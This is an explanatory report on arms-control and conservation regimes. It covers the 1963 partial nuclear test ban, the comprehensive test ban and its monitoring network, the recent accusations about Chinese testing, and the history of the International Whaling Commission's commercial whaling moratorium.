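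The Joint Chiefs doubted that these methods would catch every test. In their July memorandum they warned that the Soviets might get away with an occasional test of up to 20 kilotons high above a remote part of the southern hemisphere, a small one under water, or a very large one in space. They added that even after a test was detected, American experts would have to agree that a breach had occurred, and the government would then need evidence that could persuade other countries. The Chiefs noted that the United States had already struggled to respond to signs of Soviet atmospheric tests that June, and they expected some ambiguity about anything short of a flagrant violation.

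Kennedy argued that a secret test large enough to matter would run a substantial risk of discovery. The Soviets had less reason to take that risk because they could test legally underground. Permitting underground tests also meant that monitors did not have to detect them, which would have been their hardest task.

### The terms of the treaty

The treaty has five short articles, printed in NTI's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1963). Article I forbids each party to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and extends the ban to "any other nuclear explosion" there. That phrase covers peaceful explosions, such as blasting a canal, because outsiders could not easily tell them from weapons tests. Parties also promise not to encourage or take part in such explosions in places they do not control.

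The treaty permits underground explosions unless they cause radioactive debris "to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible. It sets no minimum amount of debris. Read literally, it forbids even a trace, which sensitive instruments might detect in amounts too small for anyone to consider dangerous.

Article IV gives the treaty unlimited duration and lets a party withdraw on three months' notice. Amendments need the approval of a majority of the parties, including all three original members, so each original member has a veto. The treaty provides for no inspectors or monitoring stations and creates no body to judge accusations of violations. In the preamble, the three governments say they seek to end all nuclear test explosions "for all time".

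### The price of the Senate's approval

Opposition from the Joint Chiefs could have denied Kennedy the two-thirds majority he needed in the Senate. In July the Chiefs had judged that a partial ban would put the United States at a military disadvantage. They thought the Soviets led in very large weapons and would keep that lead if neither side could test them. They also thought the Soviets would use underground tests to catch up with the United States in tactical weapons.

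By August the Chiefs had come round. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* (1963) still listed military disadvantages, but concluded that a deeper split between China and the Soviet Union would make up for them. Their greatest worry was that the treaty would create a "euphoria" in the West, after which governments would neglect their defences. They supported ratification on condition that the administration adopt four safeguards:

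- a comprehensive and aggressive programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, Kennedy (1963) accepted all four as part of eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". He also promised that the treaty would not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war or imply recognition of East Germany. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

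Kennedy won over the treaty's likeliest opponents by promising safeguards that would continue much of what a complete ban would have stopped. These promises outlasted his presidency. In 1977, according to a U.S. Department of Defense chronology, the Joint Chiefs sent the defence secretary their fifteenth status report on the safeguards and rated support for underground testing and the laboratories only "marginally adequate". The promises made the partial ban easier to keep, but they also committed the government to maintaining the institutions with the most to lose from a complete one.

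### Testing moves underground

The three original parties appear to have kept the treaty's central promise. The table's figures come from *Chronological Listing of Above Ground Nuclear Detonations*, an online database from Johnston's Archive.

| Country | Above-ground explosions | Years | Total force (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 216 | 1945–1962 | 153.8 |
| Soviet Union | 214 | 1949–1962 | 281.6 |
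| Britain | 21 | 1952–1958 | 10.8 |
| France | 46 | 1960–1974 | 11.4 |
| China | 23 | 1964–1980 | 21.5 |

The three treaty powers had set off 451 explosions above ground, with a combined force of about 446 megatons, and the list shows none after 1962. France and China carried out about 65 after the treaty, excluding four earlier French tests in Algeria, with a total force of less than 33 megatons. Other counts differ somewhat, but not enough to change the overall pattern. For example, Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* lists 50 atmospheric tests for France, and one common estimate of the total force for all countries is 545 megatons.

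Johnston's Archive also lists a three-kiloton explosion in 1979, which it attributes to South Africa. A Vela satellite had recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, over the ocean far to the south. Nobody has publicly established whether it was a bomb or who was responsible. Many analysts suspect Israel, perhaps with South African help, and both countries had joined the treaty. If they are right, a party broke the treaty without any formal penalty, much as the Joint Chiefs had feared.

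The change is also visible in the amount of carbon-14 in the air. Neutrons from the explosions had turned atmospheric nitrogen into this radioactive form of carbon, and by the mid-1960s the amount in the northern hemisphere's air was close to twice its natural level. It then fell steadily, and by the mid-1970s more than half of the excess had gone, because the oceans and plants were absorbing it and new tests were no longer adding enough to replace it. Radioactive decay was too slow to explain the drop, since carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years.

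The treaty contributed to this decline mainly by making an existing lull last. The superpowers had already finished their last atmospheric series in 1962, and in June 1963 Kennedy had promised not to be the first to resume. But the 1958 moratorium had begun with similar promises and ended with the largest nuclear tests in history, and the militaries on both sides still had reasons to test in the air.

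Testing continued underground. Between 1957 and 1992, governments set off about 1,350 underground nuclear explosions, most of them after the treaty. Their combined force was about 90 megatons, a sixth of the atmospheric total. Testing underground was more expensive and made some experiments on the effects of weapons impossible, but designers could still develop new warheads. The number of nuclear weapons in the world roughly doubled between 1963 and the mid-1980s.

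Underground explosions sometimes released radioactive debris into the air. In December 1970 Baneberry, an American test of about ten kilotons in Nevada, opened a crack in the ground and released a large radioactive cloud. In January 1965 the Soviet Union had used a nuclear explosion to dig a reservoir in Kazakhstan, and American monitors detected debris from it outside Soviet territory. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet Union replied that the amount was insignificant. Neither side wanted to give up the treaty over a small leak, especially since its own tests might leak too. In practice, they treated the rule on debris as a limit on serious contamination, which was looser than the wording of Article I.

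### France, China and the World Court

France and China refused to sign. France had long said it would continue its tests until the other powers agreed to nuclear disarmament. China, which exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, saw the treaty as an attempt by countries with large arsenals to stop others from catching up. Early in 1963, analysts at the American disarmament agency had predicted that a test ban could pressure both countries to stop testing soon. China kept testing in the atmosphere for 17 years after the treaty, and France for 11.

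France began testing nuclear weapons in the South Pacific in 1966, and Australia and New Zealand were worried about the fallout. In May 1973 both took France to the International Court of Justice. France had never joined the treaty, so they could not accuse it of a breach and relied on more general rules instead. Australia argued, for example, that fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and refused to take part.

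In June the Court ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian or New Zealand territory while the case continued. France tested that summer and again in 1974. In December 1974 the Court ruled that France's promises to end its atmospheric tests were binding and that the dispute therefore no longer existed. Both countries got the result they wanted, but the Court never ruled on whether atmospheric testing was illegal for countries outside the treaty.

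It is hard to say how much the case influenced France. The country was by then ready to test underground, and there is no sign that it would have stopped atmospheric tests if that had meant giving up testing altogether. China stopped atmospheric testing after 1980 without any court case. Both countries chose when to stop, and did so only after more than a decade in which the treaty did not bind them.

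### A public-health success and a missed chance

Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for international public health, and the evidence supports them. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were responsible for about nine-tenths of the explosive force released above ground, never tested above ground again. France and China refused to join, but their tests undid only a small part of the benefit.

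The treaty was less impressive as arms control. According to the Nuclear Museum, the State Department acknowledges that it had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons, although it set a precedent for later agreements. The museum also quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. That didn't happen, but the test ban's effect is hard to isolate because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the superpowers' guarantees to their allies also discouraged new programmes.

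Critics' more serious complaint is that the treaty made a complete ban harder to achieve. Weapons testing had been an obscure issue until people worried that fallout was contaminating children's milk. After the tests moved underground, most people had much less reason to care. Burr and Montford see the treaty as a sign of a deeper failure, because it helped make underground testing routine.

This argument is plausible as an account of public opinion, but less convincing as an explanation of what governments did. The American disarmament agency kept looking for a way to ban all tests. In July 1965 it suggested doing without an inspection quota. Under this proposal, a country that suspected a secret test could ask for an explanation, then demand an inspection, and leave the treaty if the other side refused. McNamara, the defence secretary, thought a complete ban would favour the United States.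 The Joint Chiefs believed that the Soviets could gain from tests too small to detect, and Moscow rejected inspections of any kind. The same disagreements had blocked a complete ban before 1963, when public alarm about fallout was at its height.

The critics are right about 1963 only if a complete ban was within reach. The two governments were close on the number of inspections, three versus five, but they had not agreed on how an inspection would work, and the Joint Chiefs would have opposed a complete ban in the Senate. The alternative that summer was probably no treaty, with a real chance that atmospheric testing would resume.

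In 1988 six countries, among them Mexico and Indonesia, tried to fulfill the promise in the preamble by proposing an amendment that would extend the ban to underground tests. They gathered enough support to force a conference, which met in January 1991. The United States told the other delegations that it would block the amendment, as Article II entitled it to do.

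## The comprehensive test ban, observed without being in force

The conference of January 1991 left underground tests legal, but the Soviet Union had carried out its last one the previous October. The United States stopped in September 1992. Four years later most governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. It has never entered into force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. Yet the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have announced no nuclear explosion since the treaty opened for signature.

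### From a 150-kiloton limit to a halt

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, so designers could continue most of their work. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. Arguments over Soviet cheating held it up in the Senate during the Reagan years, according to Arms Control Wonk's article collection *The return of nuclear testing?*.

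Much of the case that the Soviet Union had cheated depended on how analysts converted magnitude, a measure of the seismic signal, into explosive force. American experience came largely from Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs some of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is colder and stiffer, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal at distant stations. The difference is about 0.35 magnitude units, enough to make a legal test of 150 kilotons look like one of more than 400. Most seismologists came to think that the Soviet Union had observed the limit.

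In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculated the explosion's force from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, so they didn't have to rely on distant seismometers. In 1990 the governments agreed on detailed rules for such measurements, and the Senate approved the treaty.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan refused and the Soviets resumed testing after eighteen months. The next attempt had more support at home. A protest movement grew in Kazakhstan after radioactive gas escaped from tests in 1989, and the republic's president closed the test site in August 1991. Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium that October, and Russia extended it.

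In 1992, the US Congress passed a law that stopped nuclear testing for nine months, allowed a few more tests until September 1996, and then prohibited them unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush objected to the provision but signed it because it was part of a spending bill he wanted. His successor, Bill Clinton, never conducted any of the tests the law still allowed. Britain had to stop as well because it had been testing in Nevada.

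China kept testing during the halt, and France, which had paused in 1992, carried out six more tests in the South Pacific from September 1995 to January 1996, despite protests around the world. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) describes how both countries' announcements of final tests strained the treaty talks. But the Americans and Russians did not use these tests as a reason to resume their own, whereas the Soviets had used French tests that way in 1961. France and China were testing ahead of a ban they expected to join, and China's last announced test came in July 1996.

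### The treaty and its 44 gatekeepers

Negotiations began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. India blocked the final text in August 1996, objecting that the treaty set no deadline for nuclear disarmament and that India would have to join before the treaty could take effect. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

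The treaty's basic obligation repeats the 1963 ban on weapons tests and "any other nuclear explosion" but applies it in every environment (NPT Briefing Book, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The treaty has no time limit. Its withdrawal clause is like the 1963 treaty's but requires six months' notice instead of three (Peace and Health Blog, 2026).

An annex to the treaty names 44 countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 have ratified it. Russia, China and Britain insisted on a condition that would include India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want to give up testing while those countries remained free to test.

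By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing to implement the treaty. The most recent to join was Tonga, on 7 July. However, the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific states have ratified it, and nine of them are not among the 179. Six of the nine have signed (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States), while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not.

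Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, but the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when ratification needed 67 votes in favour. Opponents argued that a cheater could hide small or muffled explosions, and that the United States could not be sure its ageing weapons would still work if it never tested them again. Clinton had promised six safeguards much like Kennedy's, including one under which he would consider withdrawing if he could no longer certify an essential weapon without testing. The leaders of the armed forces supported him, and military support had helped to save the 1963 treaty. But almost every Republican voted against this one, after a short debate that neither side had prepared for properly.

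Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, but in November 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification. He presented the step as matching the American position. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would test only if the United States did. Russia still blames the United States for the treaty not taking effect, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026).

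Until the treaty enters into force, no state can demand an on-site inspection. Under its terms, a state that suspected a test could request one, and inspectors would go if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council agreed. They could search up to 1,000 square kilometres. The treaty sets no annual quota, which resolves on paper the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year that Kennedy and Khrushchev could not settle.

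### A network built before the ban

States did not wait for ratification to build the monitoring system. The plan provides for 337 facilities, of which 307 were certified by February 2026. They use four technologies:

- 170 seismic stations record waves in the ground.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations record low-frequency pressure waves in the air.
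- 80 radionuclide stations, supported by 16 laboratories, sample the air for radioactive particles, and about half are also meant to measure radioactive gases.

The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes the raw data and its analysis to every signatory. Within hours of a suspected explosion, the signatories receive estimates of its time, place, depth and magnitude. They decide for themselves whether someone has broken the ban. A small country can therefore check a superpower's accusation against shared data, which no country could do in 1958.

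Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but they can't prove that the explosion was nuclear. Radioactive xenon can provide that proof. Fission produces this gas, which can seep out through cracks in the rock because it hardly reacts with anything. A station in northern Canada picked up xenon about two weeks after North Korea's first test, in October 2006, and a Japanese station detected it 55 days after the 2013 test. The network found no clear trace after other tests, so a well-sealed test can leave analysts with only the seismic evidence.

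Governments have tested on only ten occasions since the treaty opened for signature, by the CTBTO's count. India and Pakistan each tested twice in May 1998, before most of the monitoring network existed. India said it exploded two devices of less than a kiloton each on the second occasion, but seismologists outside India found no signal from either. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries and lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Neither country has tested since 1998.

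North Korea conducted the other six tests between 2006 and 2017. The CTBTO reports that the network detected them all, but detection did not prevent them. North Korea announced its tests because it wanted others to know it had the bomb, and it kept testing as the Security Council tightened sanctions. None of the three countries had signed the treaty, so their tests did not violate it.

### What a muffled kiloton looks like

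For explosions packed tightly in hard rock, seismologists often use this relation between magnitude and explosive force:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(force in kilotons)

Because the relation is logarithmic, a tenfold increase in explosive yield adds only 0.75 to the magnitude. The table applies the relation to the magnitudes the network measured for North Korea's tests.

| Test | Magnitude | Force implied by the relation (kilotons) |
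|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 |

Many published estimates are higher, reaching about 250 kilotons for the 2017 test, partly because North Korea buried its bombs deep inside a mountain. An error of 0.1 in the seismic magnitude also changes the estimated yield by more than a third. The network is much better at detecting a test than at measuring its yield.

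A one-kiloton explosion should have a magnitude of 4.45, because the logarithm of one is zero. Now suppose that a government sets off the same bomb in a large cavity. In 1966 American scientists exploded a 380-ton nuclear device in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than they would have expected from a tightly packed bomb. This was well short of the 300-fold reduction that had worried Eisenhower's advisers. Dividing one kiloton by 70 gives 0.0143 kilotons, or about 14 tons, and the relation then gives:

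4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(0.0143) = 4.45 − 1.38 = 3.07

A monitor who wants to detect the muffled test must therefore examine events down to magnitude 3.07 instead of 4.45. Earthquakes become about ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so lowering the threshold by 1.38 multiplies their number by about 24. The world has roughly 5,000 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.45 and around 120,000 above 3.07. Blasting in mines and quarries adds many more events at the lower threshold.

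Analysts can quickly rule out most seismic events as nuclear tests. Many earthquakes occur under the sea or far deeper than anyone can drill, and others are a long way from any place where a country might test. For the rest, analysts compare types of wave. An explosion produces mainly compressional waves, whereas an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, produces stronger shear waves. But a weak event may register clearly at only one or two stations, which makes the comparison unreliable.

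Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, said in February 2026 that the network could identify explosions of about 500 tons or more. A muffled test could be larger and still escape detection, but the size of the cavity limits how much larger. A government would also have to keep the digging secret and stop the xenon from leaking. These obstacles don't rule out muffled tests of a few hundred tons, but they make it hard to hide the much larger explosions a country would need to prove a new hydrogen bomb at full power.

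### Why the major powers stopped

The five powers that agreed to stop already had a great deal of test data. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, and Britain and China 45 each. A halt preserved the American and Russian lead, much as Bethe had hoped in 1958. These numbers also help explain India's resentment, since India had tested only once before 1996.

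American laboratories also received a substitute for testing. Under the stockpile stewardship programme, which began in the mid-1990s, scientists dismantle a sample of warheads every year and look for signs of ageing. They simulate how the weapons would explode on supercomputers and check the results against records of old tests. In Nevada they use high explosive to compress amounts of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction, and at Livermore they use giant lasers to create conditions like those inside an exploding hydrogen bomb. The laboratory directors report to the president each year on whether the weapons remain reliable. So far no president has concluded that the country needs to test again for technical reasons.

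The programme met the senators' second objection in practice but also made the ban less of a constraint. A start-up in Albuquerque is building a fusion plant that will expose weapon components to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast. The work is meant to confirm that old weapons still function and that new designs will have the desired effect, according to nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), which reprints a Wall Street Journal article. The test ban keeps countries without much data from developing advanced weapons with confidence, but it does less to stop the countries that built the simulations.

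Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. China would probably have the most to learn because it has carried out so few tests. This gives the United States a strong reason not to resume first, but it also gives China more reason than the United States to test in secret.

The treaty's contribution to the halt in testing is hard to judge, since the main powers had mostly stopped before it existed. But it does make a resumption more conspicuous. A government that tested now would be breaking a thirty-year practice while being monitored by a network that almost every other country helps to run.

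### Where zero begins

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. In the early negotiations the five powers wanted to exempt small tests but disagreed about the limit. The Americans suggested a few pounds of explosive force, and the French a hundred tons or more. In August 1995 Clinton proposed allowing none, and the others eventually agreed. All five now understand the treaty to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and supports the treaty.

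In a chain reaction, neutrons released when one atom splits cause others to split. If each fission causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction is subcritical and dies out, which the treaty allows. If each causes more than one, the reaction is supercritical and grows, which breaks the ban even if the energy released is tiny. Some of the secret American experiments of 1960, which Eisenhower did not consider tests, would be illegal by this standard.

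The standard is easy to state, but outsiders can't enforce it from a distance. A supercritical experiment may release less energy than the ordinary explosive that sets it off, and a government can carry it out inside a steel vessel in a tunnel. From outside, it looks much like a permitted subcritical experiment. Telling the two apart would require radiation detectors close to the vessel.

American officials have accused Russia since 2019 of carrying out supercritical tests, and had also raised concerns about activity at Lop Nur, China's test site. On 6 February 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno went further, saying that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had muffled one on 22 June 2020 to conceal it (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026).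 Another American official later said that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75 (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026).

That magnitude corresponds to a tightly packed explosion of about five tons. If muffling weakened the signal 70-fold, the real force was about 380 tons, which fits the American account. The cavity would need to be only about 37 metres across, based on Latter's 1960 figure for full muffling. But a small earthquake or a mining blast could also produce such a signal, and a map in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) shows that earthquakes occur in the region.

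China denied the accusation. Its ambassador in Vienna, quoted by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), relied on Floyd's first statement that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Floyd was more cautious in his second statement, which the CTBTO released on 17 February. The network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and he said that data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, places both events more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site, although location estimates for such faint events can be far off.

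The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence for or against the alleged Chinese test in satellite images, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. The United States may have better intelligence that it has not published. On the public evidence, a Chinese test is possible but unproven. Russia also denies testing, and outsiders have even less evidence in its case because the United States has not identified a specific event to examine.

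### Threats to resume

President Trump had made the dispute public on 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea. He announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that further statements by senior officials left the meaning unclear. Days later the energy secretary said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin nevertheless told his officials to draw up proposals for possible preparations to test.

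The instruction became more worrying in February, when DiNanno said in a speech that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. Matching those tests could mean tiny supercritical experiments rather than large Cold War-style explosions, and other countries might not be able to detect them. But if the United States announced that it was carrying them out, Russia and China could cite the announcement to justify their own tests.

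No government had announced a new nuclear explosion by early December 2026, and the last confirmed test was still North Korea's in September 2017. On 30 September, the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled tests (NNSA, 2026). It said the United States had "determined" that China conducted a test in 2020, although the public evidence for that allegation was no stronger than in February. Floyd warned in November that a new test could set off a domino effect, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news outlet.

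The most useful proposals would let outsiders see what happens at the old test sites. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, suggested that the nuclear powers consult one another and agree on confidence-building measures there, which they could do before the treaty enters into force. In October the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

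## The moratorium on commercial whaling

The whaling moratorium has legally bound most members of the International Whaling Commission since 1986, unlike the comprehensive test ban, which almost every government observes even though it has no legal force. Japan, Norway and Iceland have continued to kill whales, mostly under exceptions that the Commission's rules allow, but they kill far fewer than whalers did before the moratorium. The Commission promised to reconsider the decision by 1990 but has never reversed it.

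### How the Commission makes rules

Fifteen governments signed the whaling convention in Washington in December 1946. Its aims, according to the preamble, are to conserve whale stocks and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Any state may join, including one with no whalers and no coast. The *1946 Whaling Convention* (1946) gives each member one vote. A simple majority decides most questions, but a change to the Schedule needs three-quarters of the votes cast, so abstentions and absences don't count.

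The convention's Schedule sets the working rules, such as which species whalers may hunt, where, when and in what numbers. Under Article V, changes to the Schedule must be based on scientific findings and take into account the interests of the whaling industry and its customers. Governments have 90 days to object to a change. If one does, the others get extra time to object as well, and the change then binds only those that did not object. Whaling countries used this right freely. For example, five of them objected when the Commission banned the non-explosive "cold" harpoon in 1981.

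Under a second exception, in Article VIII, a government may permit its citizens to kill as many whales as it thinks fit for scientific research, and the rest of the convention does not apply to those whales. The article also requires permit holders to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so the meat can legally be sold. Each government must enforce the convention by punishing its own whalers. The Commission has no inspectors of its own and cannot fine anyone.

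### Quotas that failed

For its first quarter-century the Commission counted Antarctic whales in "blue whale units". One unit was a blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, roughly in proportion to the oil each yields. The first limit was 16,000 units a season. Because there was no separate limit for each species, whalers could keep killing blue whales even as the species became rare, as long as they found enough fin whales to make the voyage profitable. The convention also forbade the Commission to divide the quota among ships, so every fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the limit was reached. By the mid-1950s the season lasted about two months.

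Scientists advised deeper cuts in catches than the whaling countries would accept. Norway and the Netherlands left the Commission in 1959 during a dispute over shares of the Antarctic catch, and for three seasons the Commission had no overall Antarctic limit. Whalers reported killing about 66,000 whales worldwide in 1961/62, the most ever. Later estimates put the number of Antarctic blue whales at about 239,000 before industrial whaling and a few hundred by the early 1970s.

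In 1972 the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium. The Commission refused, but it abandoned the blue whale unit and in 1974 adopted the New Management Procedure as a compromise. This procedure sorted whales into stocks, or regional populations, and closed the hunt for any stock below about 54 percent of its original size. It could work only if scientists knew how many whales there were and how fast they bred, which scientists often didn't. According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, such uncertainties made it hard to agree on catch limits, and members also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

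### The vote of July 1982

By 1982 the Commission had 39 members, up from 14 a decade earlier, and most of the newcomers did not hunt whales. Five members submitted proposals to end commercial whaling at that year's meeting in Brighton. The opponents of whaling had agreed beforehand to unite behind the Seychelles' proposal, which delayed the halt for three years so that existing multi-year quotas could run out and the industry could adapt. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982) includes a detailed account of the meeting by American congressional staff.

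The Seychelles' commissioner complained that some governments had withheld data from the Commission's scientists or falsified it. Norway's commissioner replied that a ban without scientific grounds would break Article V and threaten the Commission's future, and Japan agreed. Some members feared that the whaling countries would all walk out. To prevent this, the opponents of whaling accepted catch limits for 1983 in the closing hours that were about 6,000 whales higher than a committee had recommended and only about 2,000 below the existing total of about 14,000.

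The proposal passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil voted against it, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. Spain also had a whaling industry but did not vote against the proposal. Chile, China, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland abstained.

The margin was thin, although the congressional staff called it comfortable. With 32 votes counted, the proposal needed 24 and received 25. If one abstainer had voted no, the result would have been 25 out of 33, or 75.8 percent, still enough to pass. If two had voted no, it would have been 25 out of 34, or 73.5 percent, and commercial whaling would have continued.

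### Why a temporary halt became permanent

The new paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule required the Commission to assess the effects of the decision by 1990 at the latest and consider setting other catch limits. It had no provision for disagreement among the members, but it set the limits at zero "thereafter", so they stayed at zero when the members could not agree.

According to the congressional account, the sponsors preferred zero catch limits to a declared moratorium because, with zero limits, whalers would need a three-quarters majority for every stock they wanted to reopen. The Netherlands had proposed an amendment to end the halt after ten years, but withdrew it. Under that amendment, opponents of whaling would have needed a three-quarters majority to renew the ban in the mid-1990s, which they might have won, and again about ten years later, which they could not have won. In June 2006,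 members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but this simple majority had no effect on the Schedule.

The table compares the 1982 vote with two later attempts to change the Schedule.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero catch limits, 1982 | 25 | 7 | 5 | 24 of 32 |
| Japan's package to resume whaling, 2018 | 27 | 41 | 2 | 51 of 68 |
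| South Atlantic whale sanctuary, 2024 | 40 | 14 | 3 | 41 of 54 |

The Commission now has 89 members. If all of them voted, a repeal would need 67 votes and 23 could block it. Fewer usually vote, so a smaller group could block it. At the 2024 meeting in Lima, 14 votes were enough to stop the sanctuary, as The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* reported. At the same meeting, 37 governments voted for a resolution backing the moratorium and 12 voted against, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. If those 37 opposed a repeal, it would need 111 votes to pass, and the Commission has only 89 members.

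The scientific work that was supposed to precede a review did take place. After 1982 the Commission's scientists designed a new way to set catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure, which needs only a record of past catches and regular surveys of living whales. At its centre is this rule:

catch limit = 3 × productivity × (D − 0.54) × number of whales

D is the present population as a share of its size before whaling. If D is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero. For a stock of 100,000 whales with a D of 0.8 and productivity of 0.02, the limit is 3 × 0.02 × (0.8 − 0.54) × 100,000, or 1,560 whales a year. If D is 0.6, the limit falls to 360. Since nobody knows these values exactly, the procedure repeats the calculation for many plausible combinations, gives more weight to those that fit the data, and chooses a limit a little below the middle of the results. If a government stops carrying out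 surveys, the limit falls to zero over several years. The scientists tested their rule in computer simulations of a hundred years of whaling, some of which assumed that whalers had reported only half of their past catches.

The Commission declined to adopt the procedure in 1993, and the chairman of its scientific committee resigned in protest. A year later the Commission accepted it but refused to use it until members agreed on inspection rules. They then argued for over a decade about who would pay for observers, whether to track meat with DNA records, and whether an agreement would automatically lift the moratorium. Kenny's *Whaling moratorium threatened* reports that the 2006 declaration criticized the Commission for still not having completed a management scheme after 14 years of talks. Some opponents of whaling had good reasons to insist on strict inspection. Others opposed all commercial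 whaling, however well inspected, and a long negotiation served them as well as a refusal because the moratorium stayed in force during the talks.

The most serious attempt at a compromise came in 2010, when the Commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a "consensus decision" that would have created a ten-year interim period for settling the long-term disputes (International Whaling Commission, 2010). Whaling countries would have accepted lower catches under the Commission's control, and the others would have tolerated some whaling despite the moratorium. Members could not agree on the proposal. The version of the *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule* in force from December 2018 still contained the promise of a review by 1990 (International Whaling Commission, 2019).

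### Hidden catches

The old quotas had limited whaling even less than the Commission knew. In 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to the Russian president, disclosed that Soviet whalers had sent the Commission false catch figures for decades. Biologists who had sailed with the fleets had kept some of the real records, and Yulia Ivashchenko, Phillip Clapham and their colleagues used these and documents from Russian archives to reconstruct the catch. In *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), Ivashchenko and Clapham estimated that the Soviet Union had killed about 534,000 whales after the Second World War and left about 180,000 of them unreported.

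The worst deception concerned southern hemisphere humpbacks, of which Soviet fleets killed more than 48,000 and reported about 2,700. They killed about 25,000 in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. Whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand soon ran out of humpbacks and closed, and scientists there could not explain the collapse from the official catches. The Soviet economy had little need for most of this meat and oil, but planners set each fleet a production target. Crews earned bonuses for beating the target, and the ministry then raised the next one.

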